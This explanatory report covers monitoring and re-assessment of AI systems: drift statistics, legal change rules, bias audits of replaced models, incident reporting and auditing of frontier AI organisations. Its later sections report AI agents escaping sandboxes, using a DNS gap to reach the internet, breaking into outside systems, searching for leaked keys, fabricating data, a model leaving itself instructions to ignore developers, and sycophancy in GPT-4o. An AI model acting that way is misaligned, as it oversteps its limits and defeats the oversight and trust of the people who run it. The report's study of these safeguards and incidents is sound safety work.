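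The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. The 2026 amendment instead gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a template. Providers of systems in the benefits category will then have three months before their duties begin.

Until then they can work from questions such as those in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) about how the plan detects drift, how results lead to corrections, and how reports from deployers reach the provider. Reviewers of the answers will need new skills. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes extending the competence standards for assessors to cover statistical methods for detecting drift.

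*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) argues that the Act does not state how confident a provider must be that its system complies, how long that claim holds, or what rate of failure is tolerable. A provider could therefore monitor diligently and never reach a result that obliges it to act. The city can fill this gap by stating all three in its claim: "With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 summary in 100 omits an important document. This claim expires on 30 June."

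### What the city measures

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends tracking a wide set of indicators, from error rates and subgroup performance to missing data, the number of alerts and how often staff override the system. For the city, five kinds of measurement matter most:

| Measurement | The city's version | When it is available | How it can mislead |
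|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | Applicants' incomes compared with last year's | The same week | Inputs can change harmlessly, or stay the same while errors rise |
| Error rate | Share of manual checks that find a wrong payment | After a few weeks | It covers only the applications the model selected |
| Group differences | Share of correct applications selected, for single parents and others | After months | Small groups produce unstable figures |
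| Overrides | Share of summaries that caseworkers correct | The same week | It falls when summaries improve and when caseworkers stop reading the originals |
| Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 applications, and the share upheld | Weeks to months | People may not know that a model selected them |

Along with the override rate, the software should log how often caseworkers open the original documents, so the city can tell whether fewer corrections mean better summaries or less careful reading. Low complaint figures may also be misleading. In New York, most of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department.

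### Calculating input drift

A common measure of input drift is the population stability index (PSI). Analysts divide a variable into bins, compare the share of cases in each bin with an earlier baseline, and add up the results:

PSI = sum of (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share ÷ baseline share)

Suppose the city sorts last year's applicants by income into four equal bins. In a recession, the lowest bin grows to 40% of applicants and the highest shrinks to 10%:

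| Income | Baseline | Current | Difference | ln(current ÷ baseline) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.23** |

The two factors for each bin have the same sign, positive if the bin grows and negative if it shrinks, so every change adds to the total. ETSI repeats a common rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 is moderate drift, and anything higher is major drift. The fictional forecasting company in ETSI's second example sets its alarm at 0.20, and by that standard the city should investigate.

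The city cannot tell from the 0.23 alone what to look for, because the PSI would be the same if the shares had moved the other way, with 10% of applicants in the lowest bin and 40% in the highest. It also cannot tell whether the model has got worse, because the model may rank poorer applicants just as well as richer ones.

A PSI near zero doesn't rule out problems either. If the city rewords a question about a partner's income and many applicants misunderstand it, errors rise while the distribution of declared incomes may hardly change. The PSI can also stay low when a small group grows sharply. If the share of applications with Arabic documents doubles from 2% to 4%, the PSI for document language, with Arabic in one bin and all other languages in the other, is only 0.014. The dashboard would show a stable population even though twice as many people would depend on summaries that may be worse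 than average.

The usual thresholds also don't adjust for sample size. With a week's 770 applications in four bins, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.004 on average. With only the week's 38 manual checks, the average is about 0.08, and roughly one week in 20 exceeds 0.20 even when nothing has changed.

### False alarms

Statistical tests have the same problem by design. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing is wrong. If the city runs 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

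1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If an organization tests 20 metrics every week, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect 52 false alarms a year. Real metrics are correlated, so the false alarms would bunch together in fewer weeks, but the yearly average would still be 52. Staff who investigate an alarm every week and find nothing will soon stop investigating.

A fixed threshold without a statistical test can be worse. The city wanted at least 90% of families with an overdue check to get a provisional payment, so 17 out of 20 counted as a failure. But an office that averages 90% over the long run would get 17 or fewer out of 20 in about one month in three.

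The simplest remedy is to test each metric more strictly. With 20 tests, lowering the significance threshold from 5% to 0.25% reduces the chance of any false alarm from 64% to about 5%. But the city then misses more real problems. A change three times as large as the usual random variation would trigger the 5% test 85% of the time, and the stricter test only about half the time.

A control chart suits weekly figures better. It plots each one against a long-run average and raises an alarm only outside wide limits, usually three standard deviations either side. About 20% of the city's manual checks find a wrong payment, or an average of 7.6 out of 38 a week. The standard deviation is about 2.5, so the limits run from just above 0 to 15. This chart will rarely raise a false alarm, but it is slow to detect a real change. If the model deteriorates and only 10% of checks find a wrong payment, the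 chart raises an alarm only in a week when they find none, which would take more than a year on average.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is quicker because it adds up small shortfalls. The analysts choose a value halfway between the normal 7.6 errors and the 3.8 that would worry them, which is 5.7. Each week they add 5.7 minus the number of errors found to a running total, which never goes below zero, and raise an alarm when it passes 10:

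| Week | Errors found | 5.7 − errors | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.7 | 10.5 (alarm) |

No single week's result here would have crossed the control chart's limits. With these settings, the CUSUM would detect the fall after about six weeks on average and raise a false alarm less than once in ten years. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that researchers have used CUSUM charts to track the performance of medical AI.

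Another mistake is to test accumulating data repeatedly without correcting for it. An analyst who compares single parents with other applicants every week, using all the data so far, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm within ten tests and 32% within 50, even if each test alone has only a 5% chance. A sequential test corrects for this. The analyst writes down two hypotheses in advance, such as "the groups are treated alike" and "single parents wait 25% longer", and stops when the data are 20 times as likely under the second as under the first. If the first is true, the chance of ever reaching that threshold is at most 5%, however often the analyst checks.

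Sequential tests suit questions with a clear starting date. After a year of good results, the accumulated evidence that the system is working can be so strong that a new problem takes months to outweigh it. The CUSUM avoids that delay because its running total cannot fall below zero.

### When fewer flags are correct

A real alarm still needs an explanation. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm that estimates which patients will go into hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated its scores for 7.2 million veterans and compared them with what happened. They examined the 10% of patients with the highest scores each year:

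| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All patients who went into hospital or died within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Flagged patients who did | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |

The fall from 18.3% to 14.3% corresponds to about 18,300 more patients whom the algorithm wrongly flagged. Anyone monitoring only accuracy would have seen no change. Accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. An algorithm that flagged nobody would have been 97% accurate in the last year.

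Kolla and colleagues call this performance drift, and link it to changes in patients' data and to the outcome becoming less common, mostly during the pandemic. The rarer outcome explains nearly all of the fall, since the outcome became 21% less common and correct flags 22% less common. The algorithm still caught about 48% of the patients who went on to die or enter hospital, but it flagged a fixed 10% of a healthier group, so more flags were wrong. That would also explain why removing the inputs that had shifted most did not help. However, the algorithm's predicted probabilities did become less reliable for the patients at highest risk.

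The city's ranking model also selects a fixed share of applications for checks. If applicants start filling in their forms more accurately, fewer checks will find an error and the CUSUM will trigger an alarm, even though the model ranks as well as before. Retraining would not help, but the city might decide to do fewer checks.

### Outcomes that come late or never

To tell these explanations apart, the city needs to know how many of the 38,000 unchecked applications contain errors. Based on the earlier trial figures, about 2,400 of the 40,000 applications contain an error, and checking the applications the model selects finds 400 of them. The other 2,000 go unrecorded.

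Radiologists face the same gap when software reports chest X-rays by itself. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software labels normal. It warns against waiting for incident reports, because staff rarely file them for medical devices.

Each week, the city could check ten random applications that the model did not select. That is 520 a year, which adds about a quarter to the caseworkers' load. The city can check them after paying, so no family waits longer. At the current error rate, it would find about 27 errors a year. If it finds 14, applicants are making fewer mistakes. If it still finds 27 while the applications the model selects contain half as many errors as before, the model has got worse at finding errors. The sample is small, so this comparison takes most of a year.

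Other outcomes arrive late. Applicants who appeal against a refusal may wait six months for a result, so in April the refusals from March will look better than those from January because fewer appeals have finished. The analysts should compare refusals of the same age, for example by counting, for each month's refusals, the appeals won within 90 days of the refusal. The veterans' study did this by following each score for 90 days.

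ETSI (2026) announced its method as a way to detect non-conformities in real time. That is realistic for payment dates, but when it comes to wrongful refusals, the software can at best report quickly on decisions that are already months old.

### Seventeen algorithms at the Mayo Clinic

Reports from live systems are still scarce, and most come from medicine. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 algorithms that process medical images and together run more than 10,000 times a week. The clinic put the first of them into full use in 2019 but began monitoring in earnest only in 2024. Until then, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing.

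Automatic alerts cover crashes and memory use every day. Staff review weekly charts of how often each algorithm runs, how often it fails and whether the images have changed. Once a year, they collect users' opinions and look for patterns.

The simplest measurement, the weekly number of runs, was also the most useful. It dropped to zero for two algorithms. In one case, somebody had changed the label on a type of scan, so the routing software no longer recognised those scans. In the other, a change to the clinic's computer systems had cut the algorithm off, and the team retired it because a similar model was already in use. Neither algorithm had become less accurate, so an accuracy test would not have detected either problem.

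An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing. When it did, specialists had to outline the arteries by hand, which raised the median time from 19 minutes to 44. Each failure report looked unique, and only the annual review showed that many of the failures involved images from a new type of scanner. These images were often larger and more finely sliced than those the developers had used, and some jobs ran for more than an hour before crashing. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm and began developing a new model.

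Cook and colleagues described their own work and did not compare it with a hospital that monitors less, so their account cannot show how much harm the monitoring prevented. They also report more on whether the algorithms ran than on whether the outputs were correct. To check correctness, the clinic relies largely on staff who review the outputs and report errors.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those hospitals did not use continuous drift detection.

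### Requirements that resist measurement

ETSI assumes that organisations can translate the standards, laws and ethical guidelines they choose into measurements for any type of AI system. It also accepts a source of requirements only if somebody can derive metrics from it. Continuous assessment therefore leaves out any requirement that nobody can measure, and the report can show full compliance without covering it.

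Some requirements are measurable but disputed. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. An auditing tool later confirmed both claims. Continuous auditing would have kept both figures up to date, but it would not have settled which one courts should care about.

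Others can be measured with some effort. The city has to tell applicants why it is checking them, and software can confirm that every letter went out. To measure whether applicants understand the letter, a caseworker could ask ten of them each quarter to explain it in their own words and count how many can.

The hardest cases to monitor are those that leave no data or require a judgment. People who never apply because they fear a fraud check do not appear in any log. No metric can be used to decide whether catching a few hundred errors justifies analysing 40,000 people's finances, the kind of objection Amsterdam's Participation Council raised. The city can still set a review date for such questions and assign them to a named person, who would talk to advice centres and tenants' groups. ETSI's format requires a metric for every requirement, so the city would have to record these questions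 separately and make sure the auditor reads both records.

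## Re-assessing after a change or an incident

Before release, the city's caseworkers checked 300 summaries and found no omissions. That result covers one version of the language model, with one set of settings, on one year's documents. Monitoring may show that something has changed, but the city also needs a rule for when to stop relying on the old result and test again.

### Calendar triggers and event triggers

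A calendar trigger starts a new assessment on a fixed date. It is easy to enforce, because anyone can see that the date has passed, and it catches slow changes that nobody reports. But if the provider replaces the language model on a random day and the city re-assesses once a year, caseworkers rely on outdated evidence for six months on average, a period that covers about 1,000 manual checks. Re-assessing every quarter would cut that to about 250 checks, at four times the cost.

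An event trigger starts an assessment when something specific happens, such as the release of a new model version, a complaint found to be justified, or a plan to extend the system to housing benefits. It requires no assessments in a year without such events, but it only works if somebody notices the event and recognises that it calls for an assessment. New York's bias audits are triggered only by the yearly schedule, so a vendor can replace a model the day after its audit without triggering a new one.

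Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, combines the two. R-BED is a proposed framework for deciding whether an AI system may operate, and it treats every test result as something with a limited life. Its Evidence Validity Register records how long a result holds and what ends it early. The city's entry for the summaries might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 summary in 100 leaves out a document that could change the decision |
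| Evidence | 300 clean cases drawn from last year's applications |
| Configuration | Model version, the city's instructions to the model, the 30-page limit |
| Conditions tested | Ordinary files; only 20 with Arabic documents |
| Uncertainty | 95% upper limit of 1% |
| Owner | Head of the benefits office |
| Review by / expires | Six months / one year after the test |
| Ends early if | The model or the page limit changes, or a faulty summary leads to a wrongful refusal |
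| Decision that depends on it | The official's approval to use the summaries |

A change doesn't cancel all the evidence at once. The effect depends on the size of the change and on how much the evidence depends on the part that changed:

| Size of the change | Evidence depends heavily on the changed part | Depends on it to some extent | Hardly depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Check | Keep | Keep |
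| Minor | Retest | Check | Keep |
| Major | Discard | Retest | Check |

"Check" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" lets the city keep using the system under its existing approval until a stated deadline, but not extend it to new uses. If the city must discard the evidence, the claim becomes unresolved and the official must reconsider the approval. After a major change to the language model, the 300 clean summaries are invalid, but the tests of the ranking model remain valid because they never involved the language model. An approval also expires no later than the evidence it depends on.

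Srivastava states that the benefits of this approach are untested. The only worked example is an invented customer service agent that issues refunds, the default values come from judgment, and nobody knows how much work it takes to maintain such records for a large organisation. The register has no rule for many small patches that add up to a large change. Somebody also has to decide whether a change is minor or major. For a model the city buys, that person works for the provider, which may not tell the city about the change.

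### The same name, a year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured what can happen in that case. The experiment imitates a venture capital fund. A language model reads a startup's pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decides whether to invest and how many euros. Within each comparison, the pitch stays the same and only the founder's name and university vary. The 36 names signal two genders and six origins. Three of the six universities count as elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three do not (the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). This gives 216 profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

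Facchini first ran the experiment on 14 September 2025 with models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. The second round, on 14 September 2026, covered their successors and added a model from Anthropic. The third, in October 2026, used six different pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 calls in total.

By the second round, only one of the four original models was still available in the same way under its 2025 name. This was a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which customers choose because it is supposed to stay fixed. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts as before. The table shows how much each characteristic changed the amount invested, in standard deviations:

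| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university, against non-elite | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French name, against White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| University in China, against the US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in the UK, against the US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Woman, against man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The premium for an elite university fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and the premium for French names disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects found a difference between the two years that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.005). But no single effect passed the strictest test, which allows for the small number of names, so the evidence that the overall pattern changed is much stronger than the evidence that any one effect did.

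The October figures are meant to show how much the model varies over a few weeks, and in most rows they are close to September's. But this is only one repeat of one model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 0.71 to 0.88 on the elite premium in the same five weeks, a larger shift than GPT-4.1 showed in a year. Facchini repeated each model only once, so cannot say how much of this is ordinary variation. The cause of GPT-4.1's change also remains unknown, because nobody recorded in 2025 which model had actually answered.

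### What the successors did

A fund whose model disappears will usually move to the provider's next one. These are the elite premiums of the originals and their successors:

| Provider | Models | Premium in euros | Premium in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash → 3.7 Flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
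| DeepSeek | V3.1 → V4 Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
| Mistral | Large 2411 → Large 2512 | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

The direction of the effect never changed. All 16 runs on the original pitch favoured elite founders. In the last round, 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch significantly favoured them after correction for multiple testing, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

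The size of the bias is harder to interpret because measuring it in euros and in standard deviations can give conflicting results. Mistral's premium fell in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, since the new model's amounts varied much less. DeepSeek's old model gave funded elite founders about €30,000 more than other funded founders, and its new model gave them only about €9,000 more, but the gap in how often it funded the two groups grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who repeated only last year's test on the funded amounts would report that the bias had shrunk by about two-thirds and miss the wider gap in funding rates.

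The overall pattern of effects differed significantly in all four pairs. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Facchini measured both OpenAI models on the same day, but the models in the other three pairs were measured a year apart, so those differences may partly reflect the passage of time.

### Version drift, product drift and notice

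Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by altering a safety filter or a default setting. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new filter. In product drift, the provider removes the model or redirects its name to another model. Since 8 October 2026, customers who request Gemini 3.7 Flash have received Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had released the older model only 56 days earlier.

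The fund changes nothing in either case, and it may not find out. Google announced the redirect in a changelog on its website, and the model's replies do not mention it. Facchini compared how much warning the companies promise with what they gave:

| Company | Stated minimum notice | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1, which shuts down on 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Large 2411 |
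| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1 will stay until at least September 2027 |
| Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models | 2–3 weeks; 3 days for a redirect | Removed V3.1 from its shared service in May 2026 |
| Google | None for stable models | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. These notice periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of the public contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same.

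In the fictional city, repeating the test on 300 summaries takes caseworkers 100 hours. Two people could finish it with three weeks' notice, but not with three days' notice.

### How far the remedies reach

Facchini recommends that customers use a fixed version where one exists, log which model answered each request, and treat a shutdown notice or redirect as a reason to audit again. They should also test the whole decision, so that a bias cannot move to a part they don't test, as DeepSeek's did. Regulators could require providers to announce changes and to name the model version in every reply. These steps would reveal a redirect but would not reliably reveal version drift, since Claude Fable 5.1 changed while the recorded name stayed the same. The city could catch some of those changes by summarising the same 50 old files every week and comparing the results.

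Facchini also suggests auditing a whole class of models instead of one, because evidence about the class would still apply after a model is replaced. This works only for properties that the class shares. A preference for Harvard graduates may come from training data that many companies use. But the tendency to overlook a certificate in a Polish document may differ between models, in which case the city could not learn from an audit of the class whether its own model does this.

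The experiment covers a single task, with invented founders and no human investor. Nobody checked how people perceive the names, which a language model generated, and Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of results. One person coded the companies' documents with help from a language model, and large customers may have negotiated better contracts. Facchini acknowledges that a preference for elite universities is not necessarily unfair. The study gives good reason to doubt that an audit of a bought-in model stays valid for a year, but it does not show how long one does stay valid in hiring, benefits or any other field.

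### Two legal rules for changes

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Anyone else who makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider set out in advance in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

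The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software used as a medical device. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the agency. Since 2022 American law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer asks the FDA to approve a range of future changes along with the original product. The agency's final guidance, first published in December 2024, asks for three parts:

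- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner
- a protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together

If the retrained software passes, the manufacturer can release it without asking again. If it fails, the plan does not cover the release.

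| | EU AI Act | FDA plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the planned changes | For benefits systems, the provider itself | The FDA, before the product goes on sale |
| A change within the plan | No new assessment | No new submission if it passes the agreed tests |
| A change outside the plan | New assessment if it affects compliance or purpose | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |

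The European rule covers far more kinds of system but leaves more to the provider's judgment. The city could make retraining a planned change by stating in its documentation that it retrains the ranking model every six months. An FDA-style plan would also need a pass mark, for example that the new model finds at least 380 errors in the trial where the current one finds 396. Adding a new data field would fall outside the plan. The city could adopt such a plan voluntarily, ideally with an outsider approving the pass marks.

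Neither rule solves the problem Facchini describes, because a manufacturer or a city can plan only its own changes. Facchini reads the AI Act as setting no notice period for changes to a general-purpose model used in another organization's high-risk system.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change can also pass every planned test and still be harmful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case in unusual detail. OpenAI had already released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT. The next update combined several improvements, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually.

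One of the changes rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. But the trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it rewarded the same behaviour as the training did. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they had no figures to support this because none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable results and released the update.

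| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its account |

The updated model had flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said releasing it was the wrong decision and changed its procedure. Behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the user trials look good. The company also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle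 changes. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small, so organisations relying on ChatGPT had no notice to prompt a re-assessment.

The promise to let testers' unease block a release is the most useful of these changes, and the hardest to keep, because testers will often feel that something is slightly off and may be wrong most of the time. Instead of blocking the release whenever a tester raises such a concern, an organisation could investigate it briefly. In this case, a day spent asking the model to endorse bad ideas would probably have let testers measure what they had sensed.

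### Learning from near misses

An incident or a near miss can invalidate evidence even if nobody has changed the system. In a near miss, a fault occurs but someone stops it before it does harm. For example, a caseworker who is about to refuse an applicant might open the original file and find a medical certificate on page 34 that the summary left out. Srivastava describes six stages for such cases: discover, reproduce, contain, fix, verify and learn.

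The city's staff first run the same file again to see whether the fault recurs. To contain it, they tell caseworkers to read in full every file longer than 30 pages. The analysts then raise the page limit, and someone outside their team tests the fix on this file and similar ones. In the last stage, Srivastava requires at least one change to the evaluation itself. The city adds long files to its test set, which had missed the fault, and marks the old result as invalid for such files.

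Reported near misses can fall because staff are catching fewer errors. The impact assessment expected about 20 manual checks a year to involve a summary with an important omission. If caseworkers catch 18 of these omissions, the city logs 18 near misses and 2 applicants suffer harm. If caseworkers grow careless and catch only 10, the city logs 10 near misses and 10 applicants suffer harm. The city can check whether staff are missing more errors by planting a few faulty summaries and counting how many they notice.

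### Who must report, and how fast

For high-risk systems, the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report a serious incident to the national regulator, and a deployer that discovers one must immediately tell the provider and the regulator. Because these duties depend on the high-risk rules, they will apply to the city from December 2027.

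California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law identifies these developers by the amount of computing used in training.

| Law | Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act (text of 2024) | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement affecting people in several member states | 2 days |
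| AI Act | Death | 10 days |
| AI Act | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The European deadlines run from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident. It must report sooner if it has established that the system probably caused the harm, and it may send an incomplete report first. Before informing the regulator, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could hide the cause. The city should therefore save the model version, settings and logs before it repairs anything.

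A deadline that starts when an incident becomes known does not limit how long the incident can go unnoticed. If the city wrongly refuses an applicant, who then waits six months for an appeal, the 15 days may begin only after the appeal succeeds.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary EU code of practice uses similar deadlines and adds a five-day deadline for serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model. One event may therefore fall under several definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the AI Act, warns that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

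SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, so most near misses would not qualify. The definition covers deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model, or by someone tampering with or stealing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

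OpenAI has set up a broader, voluntary procedure for disclosing safety incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve other companies, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders.

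In one of the first six cases, a model searched for other people's leaked access keys and then made up earnings data. In another, an unreleased model left itself instructions to ignore its developers' messages. The earliest case dated from October 2025, eleven months before publication. Such reports let other developers test for the same behaviour in their own models. But OpenAI decides what to publish, and it can delay details for legal or security reasons.

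### OpenAI stops training in September 2026

The procedure was tested four days later. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work. The company strengthened its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it trains and tests models, and then resumed training.

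On 20 September an agent in training was practising web searches in one of these sandboxes. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) reports that the agent tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers began work three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (Forkast, 2026) reports that the shutdown failed and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alarm.

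OpenAI paused training, evaluation and any use of its newest models that involved tools. It closed the gap at two separate layers and published a technical report on 25 September, five business days after the incident. Three days later, it published its call for safety cases in frontier training. The pause ended on 1 October.

OpenAI described the escape as less serious than July's, so the decision to stop is evidence that the company will interrupt expensive work over something close to a near miss. It is weaker evidence about the repairs. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. In R-BED's terms, each repair is a new claim that needs its own test, and here the test turned out to be an agent's escape during training. OpenAI also decided for itself when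 the evidence was good enough to resume.

Since the pause, OpenAI has run frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It can now stop a job within 35 seconds, counted from the halt order. But in September most of the delay came after the alarm had sounded and people were already looking at the case, so the time from the alarm to the stop would be a more useful figure.

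## Auditing the organisation behind the system

The filtering gap and the failed shutdown of September 2026 were faults in the equipment and procedures around OpenAI's model, so tests of the model alone would not have revealed them. Similarly, the fictional city's staff can count faulty summaries but cannot see how their provider operates. An audit of the organisation examines whether the provider protects the model's files, responds to its own alarms and would tell the city about a change.

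### How a good system test can mislead

An auditor who judges a whole company by one part of it makes what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls an abstraction error. Risk comes from software, computing hardware and governance acting together, so a clean result for one model covers only some of it. The error takes four forms, which might look like this at the city's provider:

| Error | What the auditor finds | What the auditor misses |
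|---|---|---|
| Looking only at the best-behaved system | The newest model resists hidden instructions | The city still uses an older model that follows them |
| Relying on a configuration that has changed | The model passes with a safety filter on | An engineer later switched the filter off to speed up replies |
| Assuming that safe parts are safe together | The summaries are accurate, and a separate tool sends letters correctly | Once someone connects the two, an instruction hidden in a document can send a letter |
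| Inferring internal security from product security | Customers cannot reach each other's data | Any employee can copy the model's files |

Weak internal security has already contributed to incidents at Anthropic. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had connected them to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models also ran without the safeguards that customers get, so an auditor who examined only the released product would have seen a different configuration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents known by August partly to a failure of operational security, and also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness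 to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that this search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found the fourth incident in that set in August, while assembling records for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Preparing for the review thus exposed a gap in the company's own search before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

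### How much an auditor can verify

*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL):

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the conclusion covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of one system | The best of current practice, recommended as a minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
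| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Few assumptions; at AAL-4, enough evidence to rule out significant deception | All relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible |

The auditor needs more access at each successive level. This access can include the model's internals, the training process, governance records, interviews with staff and records of how the company allocates its computing power. The computing records could reveal a large training run that the company had not disclosed.

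A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The paper also suggests having AI software summarise what the company cannot share directly. Like the city's caseworkers, the auditor couldn't tell from a summary what it left out, and the problem would be worse if the audited company supplied the software.

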